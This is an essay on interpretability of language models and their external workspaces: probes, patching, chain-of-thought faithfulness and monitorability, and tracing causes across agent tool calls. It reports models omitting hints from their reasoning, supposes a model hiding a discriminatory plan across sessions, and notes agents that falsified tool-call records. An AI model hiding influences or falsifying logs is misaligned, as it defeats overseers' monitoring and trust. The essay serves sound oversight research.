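In *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, Grzankowski (2024) makes a philosophical argument for examining a system's internal processes even when its answers are right. He was responding to Microsoft researchers who had concluded from GPT-4's performance on varied tasks that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence. In his view, intelligence depends on how a system arrives at its answers, and different processes can produce the same answers. When a child passes a psychological test, we can infer a good deal about how the child did it because we know that children's brains resemble adults'. We have no such background knowledge about language models, so we have to look inside them.

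One study examined how GPT-2 Small completes a sentence in which John and Mary go shopping and the text breaks off at "John gave a bottle of milk to". The network continues with "Mary", as a person would. The researchers traced the process and found that the network identified the names in the sentence, excluded the one that appeared twice and wrote the other. This is simpler than reasoning that people don't usually give things to themselves, as a person might.

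Grzankowski is more impressed by the network that learned to play Othello. The researchers decoded the board from its activations, then changed the encoded state of a square in the middle of a forward pass, and the network's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. He connects this to the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that an internal state represents something when a system has come to use that state because of what it indicates. On this view, training can give a network representations whose meaning doesn't depend on how an engineer interprets them.

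Grzankowski argues convincingly against judging by behaviour alone, but his argument supports examining the whole process, some of which may be outside the network. He discusses Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. Investigators tried blinders, different questioners, and questioners who didn't know the answer, and found that the horse was responding to unintentional cues from people who did. Inspecting the horse's brain might have shown that it wasn't multiplying, but not that the questioner was. Similarly, in Grzankowski's version of Searle's Chinese room, the person inside receives messages on a whiteboard and writes replies by following a flowchart. Someone who looked only inside the person's head would find the step they were on but not the whole flowchart, which is elsewhere in the room.

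### Sorting a list two numbers at a time

To see what the standard methods would find in such a case, suppose a program keeps a list of numbers and shows a network two adjacent numbers at a time. The network replies "swap" if the left number is larger and "keep" otherwise. The program carries out the reply and moves one place to the right. When it reaches the end of the list, it starts a new sweep from the left, and it stops after a sweep with no swaps. Sorting the list 4, 1, 3, 2 this way takes nine calls to the network.

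| Call | List before the call | Network sees | Network replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 1 3 2 | 4, 1 | swap |
| 2 | 1 4 3 2 | 4, 3 | swap |
| 3 | 1 3 4 2 | 4, 2 | swap |
| 4 | 1 3 2 4 | 1, 3 | keep |
| 5 | 1 3 2 4 | 3, 2 | swap |
| 6 | 1 2 3 4 | 3, 4 | keep |
| 7 | 1 2 3 4 | 1, 2 | keep |
| 8 | 1 2 3 4 | 2, 3 | keep |
| 9 | 1 2 3 4 | 3, 4 | keep |

At the start, four pairs are in the wrong order: 4 comes before 1, 3 and 2, and 3 comes before 2. Each swap corrects one pair without changing the order of any other, so sorting the list takes exactly four swaps. The network compares two numbers in each call and keeps nothing between calls, so it never represents the whole list or its sorted order.

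In the fifth call, the network sees 3 and 2. A *probe* for whether the left number is larger should work well. A probe for the whole sorted list should fail, as long as researchers test it on lists with different sets of numbers, since every arrangement of 1, 2, 3 and 4 has the same sorted order. But a probe for whether the list is already sorted would do surprisingly well, because a list can't be sorted if the pair is out of order. A probe that predicted "sorted" whenever the pair was in order would be right in eight of the nine calls, all except the fourth, although the network has no access to the rest of the list.

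*Activation patching* would show that the comparison causes the reply. If researchers replaced the activations in the fifth call with those for the pair 2, 3, the network would reply "keep". The program would then complete a sweep without a swap and stop with the list unsorted, at 1, 3, 2, 4. But if they made the network reply "keep" in the first call instead, the program would still sort the list, because the next sweep would move the 4 to the end. The network makes the same kind of mistake in both cases, and researchers couldn't tell from its activations why only the one in the fifth call spoils the result, since that depends on the list and on the program's rule for stopping.

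An *attribution graph* of the fifth call would lead from features for 3 and 2, through something like "the left number is larger", to "swap". This would fully explain the reply, but not why 3 and 2 were neighbours. They were neighbours because the network had replied "swap" in the third call. Neither call's graph would include this connection, because it runs through the list.

The example depends on how little information the program gives the network. A language model with all four numbers in its context might well represent the sorted order in a single pass, and the theory allows a network of fixed depth to sort.

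### A file, a tool and a set of lending rules

A system can also use facts that are stored in files and never reach the network. Suppose a model handles orders for a shop and writes a command that copies a customer's address from a file onto a shipping label. The harness runs the command and returns only "done". The address determines where the parcel goes, but it never enters the context, so no probe could find it in the activations. If the file had contained a different address, the activations would have been identical, but the parcel would have gone somewhere else.

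As with the SHA-256 hash, the procedure behind a tool's result may be missing from the model's activations. Suppose a model converts prices by calling a currency program that gives the wrong result because it uses last year's exchange rate. Patching could show that the model's answer depends on the program's output, and an attribution graph could trace the answer back to the tokens of that output. Neither could trace the error further, because it is in the program's code or data.

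The most worrying case is a harmful outcome that no step represents. Grzankowski imagines a bank that finds two of its models have approved no mortgages for Hispanic American applicants. One model tracks an irrelevant property that happens to coincide with being Hispanic American. The other represents ethnicity and bases its decisions on it. He considers both unacceptable but thinks only the second implements racism. Researchers would have to look inside the models to tell which is which.

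His example can be extended to a system in which the problem comes from several rules together, rather than from the network or any one rule. Suppose the bank asks a language model to revise three lending rules in three separate sessions. In the first, to reduce missed payments, the model requires applicants to have lived at one address for five years. In the second, to shorten the form, it removes an exception for people with a good reference from a landlord. In the third, to reduce fraud, it stops accepting credit records from abroad. Ordinary software applies the new rules, which together exclude nearly everyone from one ethnic group in the area. No session included data on ethnicity, the other two changes or the resulting decisions. Probes for ethnicity or an intention to discriminate would correctly be negative in every session, but someone who looked at the bank's approvals would see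 the problem immediately.

Examining activations works much better when the network represents the harm. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the J-lens showed words such as "secretly" and "trick". If a model had deliberately divided the discriminatory policy into three harmless-looking tasks, at least one pass would presumably have represented the policy, and researchers who examined that pass might find it. But selection could produce the same three rules without a planner, if software kept any rule change that increased profits, much as evolutionary coding systems keep programs that score well.

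### Would someone who could read every pass miss anything?

A serious objection to this argument is that text in the context, whether it comes from a file, a tool or another agent, can affect the next token only through the activations of a forward pass. Someone who could read every activation in every pass, completely and correctly, would therefore see every influence on what the model wrote.

In the sorting example, someone who could read the network's activations on every call would know that it received 4 and 1, then 4 and 3, then 4 and 2, and that it output "swap" each time. If they also knew that the program moved one place to the right after each call, they could work out that the original list was 4, 1, 3, 2. Records of all nine calls, with two numbers in each, would be enough to reconstruct the entire sort, although no single record contains it.

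But the reader has to get the program's rule from somewhere else. The same nine records could have come from a program that did no sorting and sent the network unrelated pairs from nine different lists. To tell which happened, the reader has to connect the passes using information in the harness and the list. Similarly, a complete reader of the currency example would see everything that made the model give its answer but couldn't tell why the currency program returned the wrong amount. The objection also covers only influences on what the model writes, and the address on the shipping label affected where the parcel went without affecting any tokens.

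How much of the explanation lies outside the activations depends on the system. In an ordinary chain of thought, the forward passes are easy to connect because each adds one token to a text that stays in the context, and the cache keeps the activations from earlier positions. Someone who could fully interpret the activations would need little else to explain the reasoning. More of it lies outside the activations when the harness deletes text, chooses which passages to load, runs code or carries messages between agents.

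No existing method comes close to a complete reading of a model's activations. The J-lens directions active at any one time account for at most a tenth of the variation in Claude's activations. The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and researchers can't make sense of some of its readings. Even a good reading is a list of words, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", without the relations between them.

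### What studies of trained models have missed

A particular method can easily miss something that a trained network represents. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage whose lines had a fixed width, it broke its own lines at about the right place, so it must have been tracking their length. But the J-lens showed no numbers, and swapping the lens's representations of numbers in the forties for those of numbers in the sixties had no effect on where the line ended. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. During the continuation, the activations contained the length in a form that the lens doesn't detect, and a better method could find it. A researcher who relied on the lens alone might have concluded that the model wasn't tracking length while it continued the passage.

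Schuurmans's Turing machine is different because its program never entered the activations of the trained model it used. Schuurmans had designed the prompts that way, so he did not need an activation study to know this.

Neither case demonstrates that researchers examining a trained model's activations missed a plan because the model had spread it across its workspace. In such a case, the model would be using a scratchpad or files as it chose, and no single pass would represent the whole plan. None of the four activation studies tested for this. To demonstrate it cleanly, researchers would have to establish that the system was following a particular plan, and that their methods could detect such a plan in a network that did represent it.

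Some evidence from trained models, however, suggests that networks plan ahead internally. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that when Claude was completing a rhyming couplet after the line "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" before the model wrote the second line, "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light" in the activations, the ending became "morning light", so the network had used the planned rhyme to choose the word before it. It is much harder to test whether networks do the same for a solution of 16,000 tokens or a project that lasts several sessions, because a long plan may have no single word for the lens to show.

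## How to study the network and its workspace together

The simplest way to follow a solution of 16,000 tokens is to read it. Reading requires no access to the network's activations, and a second model can do it. It shows what information the text made available to later passes, but not whether those passes used the information or whether something the model never wrote down influenced the answer.

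### Planting a hint

Researchers can test whether models mention what influences them by planting an influence. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues gave two reasoning models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the options. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had presumably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. In their results, as reported in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

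Those results are for models from early 2025. Young ran a similar test on 12 models with public weights, most of them newer, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the cases where it had changed their answer. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with model size. Young also scored the same texts by searching for keywords and sending any text without them to a panel of three other models.

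| What the hint claimed | Answers changed | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag gives this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
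| This comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two scores for the professor hint differ by more than 40 percentage points. The keyword search counted any mention of the professor's belief, while Claude judged whether the reasoning depended on it. A chain of thought that mentions the professor but presents the same answer as independently reached could pass the first test and fail the second. DeepSeek-R1 also scored 74.8% with Claude as the judge, almost double the figure from 2025. Young suggests this is because the new hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition and the model may have changed. These percentages are therefore useful for comparing models under the same test, but not for estimating how often a model's chain of thought is faithful in general.

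Young compared only one run with the hint and one without, so some answers probably changed by chance, and in those cases the model had no influence from the hint to acknowledge. This matters most for the hint about an earlier conversation, which changed only 650 of 5,976 answers.

A reader can also learn different things from a model's chain of thought than from its final answer. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B used words related to the hint in 93.0% of its chains of thought but in none of its final answers. Young regards this as suppression, though the model may simply leave most of its reasoning out of them.

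### Whether a chain of thought is an explanation

Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain how a model reached its answer. They consider a chain of thought faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on those steps, and the steps include every relevant cause of the answer. If replacing a step with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged, the answer does not depend on that step.

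A model's written reasoning doesn't always show how it reached its answer. Researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. The models often chose that position on new questions, but their explanations never mentioned it. In another case, a model calculated that the long side of a triangle was 16, then used the correct length of 13 a few lines later without comment, so the mistaken step can't have produced the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using a remembered pattern for adding numbers of about that size, but described a different method when asked how it had done the sum.

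Soundness seems out of place as a condition, since a model that reasons badly would fail it even if it wrote down exactly how it reasoned. The other two conditions are reasonable, and the examples show that a convincing text can fail them. Barez and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers involving chains of thought treat them as a way to interpret a model, including 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems. They want researchers to test chains of thought, for example by changing the text or patching activations. They don't want people to stop using them, because they help users follow and check an answer.

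*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies, universities and safety organisations, gives a more hopeful view. The paper argues that a network's layers limit its serial depth, so when a task needs more serial steps than the layers allow, some intermediate results have to appear in the text. Korbak and colleagues expect people to be able to understand these results by default, because models learn to write from human language. If the most dangerous actions require long planning, someone who monitors the chain of thought should be able to find some of that planning there.

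They distinguish this necessity from a model's propensity to write out reasoning it could have done in its activations. A propensity is less reliable, because further training might remove it, or a model might suppress it if it knew someone was reading. The hint experiments mostly measure propensity, since a model can pick the option a professor prefers without writing out any steps. A low score on those tests is therefore weak evidence about tasks that a model can't do without writing.

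The two positions are compatible, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is an author of both papers. Text can be necessary to a computation without fully explaining it. Suppose a model has to choose between two suppliers, and the prompt mentions that the manager likes one of them. The comparison involves hundreds of prices, so the model has to write out its sums. It adds delivery charges for one supplier and leaves them out for the manager's favourite, without giving a reason. The model needs every figure it writes, and a careful reader could notice the missing charges. But the reader couldn't learn from the text that the manager's preference caused the omission.

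Networks can also use the text and bypass it at the same time. *How to think step-by-step* (Dutta, Singh and colleagues, 2024) found several parallel pathways to an answer in Llama-2 7B, some drawing on the original question and others on the steps the model had written. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes written reasoning as a mixture of step-by-step work, parallel shortcuts and occasional rationalisation after the fact. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that how much a model relies on the written steps also depends on the difficulty of the task, as we would expect from Korbak and colleagues' argument.

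Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a chain of thought for a hard task could contain only innocent steps while a short piece of harmful reasoning stays in the activations, and that some dangerous actions may require little reasoning at all. As models become able to do more reasoning without writing, fewer tasks will require them to write it out. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its earlier models.

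*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes an easy way to track such changes. A capable language model rates each chain of thought for legibility (how easy it is to follow) and coverage (how much of the reasoning it includes). But the rating model receives only the text. In the supplier example, it might flag the missing delivery charges, but it couldn't detect the preference behind the omission.

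### Resampling a sentence

Experiments that edit a value on the page show whether later passes use that value. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied the same idea to whole sentences and let the model write the replacements. To test a sentence, they stopped the model just before it and had the model continue to an answer 100 times. Then they kept the original sentence and had the model continue from there 100 times. They compared the two sets of answers with a standard measure of the difference between distributions:

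importance = Σ p(a) ln( p(a) / q(a) ), summed over the answers a

Here p(a) is the share of continuations that reach answer a without the original sentence, and q(a) is the share that reach it with the sentence. If the sentence doesn't change these shares, its importance is zero. Many replacements only reword the original, so Bogdan and colleagues counted only those with a clearly different meaning.

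Suppose the right answer is 19 and the model sometimes gets 20 instead. With the original sentence, 90 of 100 continuations end in 19. When that sentence is replaced, 55 of 100 do, which gives it an importance of 0.41. But half of the replacements only rephrase the original, and 45 of those 50 continuations end in 19. The other 50 replacements say something different, and only 10 of their continuations end in 19. If we count only those 50, the probability of 19 falls to 0.2 and the importance rises to 1.36.

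These numbers are invented, but the question is from one of the study's problems: how many binary digits does the base-16 number 66666 have? Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model was heading for an answer of 20. This is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. As the model wrote sentences 6 to 12, its chance of reaching the right answer fell steadily. In sentence 13, it switched to converting the number to decimal first, and its chance of success rose sharply. It found that the number is 419,430, which has 19 binary digits. It then noticed the conflict with its earlier answer, checked its work and found the mistake.

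An older method stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. It missed the importance of sentence 13, because that sentence contained a plan and no result. It also ranked calculations as the most important type of sentence. When Bogdan and colleagues resampled instead, sentences containing plans or doubts had more influence than those containing calculations or recalled facts. An essential calculation can still score low, because if the plan already calls for it, the model will do the same calculation after almost any replacement.

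The study covered 20 solutions to 10 hard maths problems by one model, a 14-billion-weight network trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The model solved each problem between a quarter and three quarters of the time, which left plenty of room for a single sentence to change the outcome. Sentences might matter less on problems that a model nearly always solves.

Resampling is particularly good for testing whether reasoning is absent until the model writes it. In the ordinary loop, the activations before a sentence depend only on the text so far, so they are the same at the start of all 100 continuations. If half of these end in 19 and half in 20, those activations did not determine the answer, although the network may have represented both possibilities. If all 100 end in 19, the answer may still have been absent at the start, because the model may work it out reliably every time.

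The method requires only the ability to restart a model from a chosen point in its text, not access to its activations. But it takes a lot of compute. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Even if the continuations that include one sentence are reused as those that leave out the next, a full solution needs about 14,000 continuations. If each rewrites half of the solution on average, the model has to produce about 30 million tokens, or about 7,000 times the length of the original.

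With access to the network, researchers can look for links between sentences with less computation than resampling requires. Bogdan and colleagues blocked all later tokens from attending to one sentence, then measured how much the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. In the base-16 problem, this linked the decision to recheck the answer with the sentence that pointed out the conflict and the one that explained it. Across the 20 solutions, though, the links agreed only weakly with those from resampling (average rank correlation 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart). Some disagreement is expected because blocking attention is meant to isolate direct effects, while resampling also includes indirect ones. Blocking attention also creates conditions that were absent from the network's training, so a link found only this way needs checking.

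### Predicting errors from the computation behind each step

Resampling can show that a step changed the answer, but not how the network produced that step. An attribution graph can show part of this process. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the graph's shape reveals if a written step is right. The researchers replaced part of each layer in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A transcoder imitates the part it replaces while using only a few features at a time.

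For each step of a solution, the researchers drew a graph of how features affected one another and the output. They summarised each graph in numbers, such as how many features were active, how strong they were and how densely they were connected. They then trained a classifier on labelled examples to predict from these numbers whether the step was right. A program labelled the steps for the arithmetic and logic problems, and a larger language model labelled most of the steps for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

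The table gives the chance that the method rated a randomly chosen wrong step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would give 50%. The last column shows how many right steps the method would flag if it were set to catch 95% of the wrong ones.

| Problems | Graph method | Best alternative | Right steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 92.5% | 76.5% | 37% |
| Logic | 75.9% | 58.8% | 79% |
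| GSM8K | 70.2% | 62.6% | 80% |

The graphs contained more information about errors than the output probabilities or the simple probes that Zhao and colleagues used for comparison. But on school maths, the method would flag four out of five correct steps as errors. It also transferred badly, as a classifier trained on arithmetic scored only 57.0% on GSM8K, below the best alternative. A classifier trained on all three sets did well on each.

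Zhao and colleagues used a graph to correct a model's mistake in calculating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). The model wrote 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied 14 by 7 instead of first adding 7. The graph contained an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set this feature to zero and ran the step again, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature. These two cases show that researchers can use the graphs to find the causes of errors, but not how often this works.

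This method needs the model's weights, a transcoder for every layer and a large set of labelled steps. Zhao and colleagues say it requires too much computation for practical use. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* similarly says that tracing circuits by hand takes so much work that researchers can do it only for individual examples. The graphs also describe a network in which transcoders replace some of the original parts, and this network may not always behave like the original.

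The graph method is most useful for studying reasoning that might be beyond one pass, because it examines how the network gets from one written step to the next. However, a wrong step shows only that this network failed there, and a normal graph for one step doesn't guarantee that the solution is correct. If the model had wrongly written 5 + 9 = 13, the graph for the next step, 13 + 7 = 20, could still have been normal. To find the mistake, a researcher would have to trace the 13 back through the text to the step that produced it.

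### Tracing a cause through several calls

One step in an agent may affect the result through a search, a file and several later calls to the model. One way to test for this effect is to redo the step, let the agent continue and see whether the result changes. Mahale (2026) shows in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* that this test can mislead because the later steps also involve chance.

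His example has four steps, but only the second and fourth affect the result. The second is a retrieval that returns 0 or 1 with equal probability. The fourth is a tool call that copies the retrieved value nine times out of ten and reverses it otherwise. The result is the average of the two values. In the run he examines, the retrieval returned 1 and the tool call copied it, so the result was 1. The table shows how much the result changes on average when researchers redo each step in three ways.

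| Step redone | Later steps run afresh | Later steps keep their original random draws | Later steps keep their original actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No effect | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 3. No effect | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

If researchers redo the irrelevant first step and rerun the later steps with new random draws, the first step seems to matter exactly as much as the retrieval, because the retrieval gets a new chance to return 0. Researchers can avoid this by reusing the random draws from the original run. A later step then changes only if its input does, so the irrelevant steps have no effect.

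The last column separates the retrieval's direct effect on the result from its effect through the tool call. If the tool call keeps its original value of 1 whatever the retrieval returns, the result falls by 0.25 on average, which is the direct effect. The other 0.25 comes from the retrieval's influence on the tool call.

Even with the original draws, an effect of zero doesn't prove that a step was irrelevant. In one run out of ten, the tool call reverses the retrieved value. The result is then the average of a 0 and a 1, so it is 0.5 whichever value the retrieval returns. The retrieval seems to have no effect because its two routes to the result cancel out.

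Researchers can't measure a step's effect by rerunning it if it always gives the same output. For example, a currency program with last year's exchange rate would return the same wrong price every time. To measure the error's effect, researchers would have to replace that price with the correct one and rerun the rest of the process.

Tracing across calls can show that a result depended on several calls and on what passed between them. Researchers would also have to examine the activations in each call, because tracing alone can't rule out that a single call represented the entire plan.

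Mahale checked his formulas against a simulation of the four-step example. He also planned a test on a working system but did not run it because no suitable system was available. Real agents are harder to study than the example. Changing a step changes the text the model reads next, so the same random draw may pick a quite different word. Even the same text and random seed can produce different output, because commercial servers process many requests together and the grouping can slightly change the calculations.

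### Records of tool calls and file versions

Researchers can replay a step only if someone has recorded what went into it. For a system with tools and files, this means keeping at least:

- the exact context of each call, with the model version and the random draws
- each tool's input and output, and the version of its code
- the contents of each file before and after every change
- the ranked results of each search, including passages that the harness didn't load

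A researcher could use these records to trace a wrong price to an old exchange rate, or to find that the passage the model needed was ranked eleventh. The harness should write the records itself, since some agents in METR's investigation falsified tool calls in their own transcripts.

In principle, nobody has to store the activations, because in the ordinary loop anyone with the weights and the exact context can recompute them. If software deletes text but keeps the activations computed from it, the record must also include the deleted text. The weights also have to remain available, which was a problem for METR because OpenAI had deactivated the main model.

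These records take up much less space than activations, but they can still be large, and they may contain private information. A full history of the shop's shipping labels, for example, would include every customer's address. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* that few deployed systems keep detailed logs of intermediate states or of messages between agents. European law has a related gap. Mahale points out that a right to an explanation under the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2026, but the record-keeping duties that could support such explanations for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027.

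Researchers can learn different things from records and activations. In the example of the bank with three revised lending rules, they could run the same applications through every combination of old and new rules to find which changes together excluded people from one ethnic group. They would need each version of the rules, but no access to the model. To find out whether the model had intended that result, they would have to examine its activations in the three sessions, which they could recompute from the recorded contexts.

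### Interpretability of whole agents

Several papers from 2026 call for methods that explain an agent's behaviour over a whole task. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues give the example of an agent that misreads something, reasons from the mistake two steps later, picks the wrong tool two steps after that and fails three steps after that. An explanation of the last step alone would miss the cause. They also argue against applying SHAP, a popular method that measures each part's contribution by comparing results with and without it. An agent that can't perceive anything usually can't complete any later step, so removing perception is a poor way to measure how much it contributed.

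Some researchers have proposed tools that follow errors through time and across agents, and want explanations to be judged by whether they help people predict and prevent failures. Their most useful suggestion is to build test systems with deliberately planted faults, so that researchers know the right explanation in advance. They report no experiments. *From Features to Actions* (2026) similarly argues for explaining the full sequence of states, actions and observations rather than single predictions.

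Other researchers have begun to test ways of finding the parts of a record that led to an action. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) tries to attribute an agent's actions to items in its memory or to the output of its tools, but evaluates the method on only eight specially constructed cases. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) offers a benchmark in which methods rank the messages, tool results and memories in a long record by how much they contributed to a behaviour. Scoring these rankings against annotations makes the methods easier to compare, but if the annotations are mistaken, a method could match them and still be wrong about the cause.

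In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) applied interpretability methods to an agent on live websites. At each step, the harness gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a list of the actions available on the page. In 32.6% of 2,071 actions, the model chose something that wasn't on the list, often a search box that didn't exist. Software can easily catch this error by checking the list, so the interesting question is why the model makes it.

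A probe could partly predict the error before the model had written anything, scoring 0.80 where guessing would score 0.5. Shifting the activations along the direction the probe had found corrected 85% of the errors but spoiled 7% of the valid actions. This is good evidence that the activations at that point help to cause the error, but it doesn't show what in the page or the earlier steps produced them.

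Attempts to find the responsible parts of the network were much less successful. The best combination of changes to attention heads and other components corrected only 8.9% of the errors. Activation patching showed that the list of actions influenced the choice, but not which property of the list mattered. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same value earlier, and when the researchers corrupted the list, the model recovered the value from its history. An experiment that changed only the list would have wrongly suggested that the model didn't need the information.

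Aghzal and colleagues also tried to create matched pairs of runs by removing the valid action that the model had chosen. The model made up an action in only 38% of these cases. Once the two runs diverged, their pages and histories differed, so the researchers could no longer compare them step by step. The probe's direction lost much of its effect after a small change in how the prompt listed the actions, so a correction that works with one harness may fail with another.
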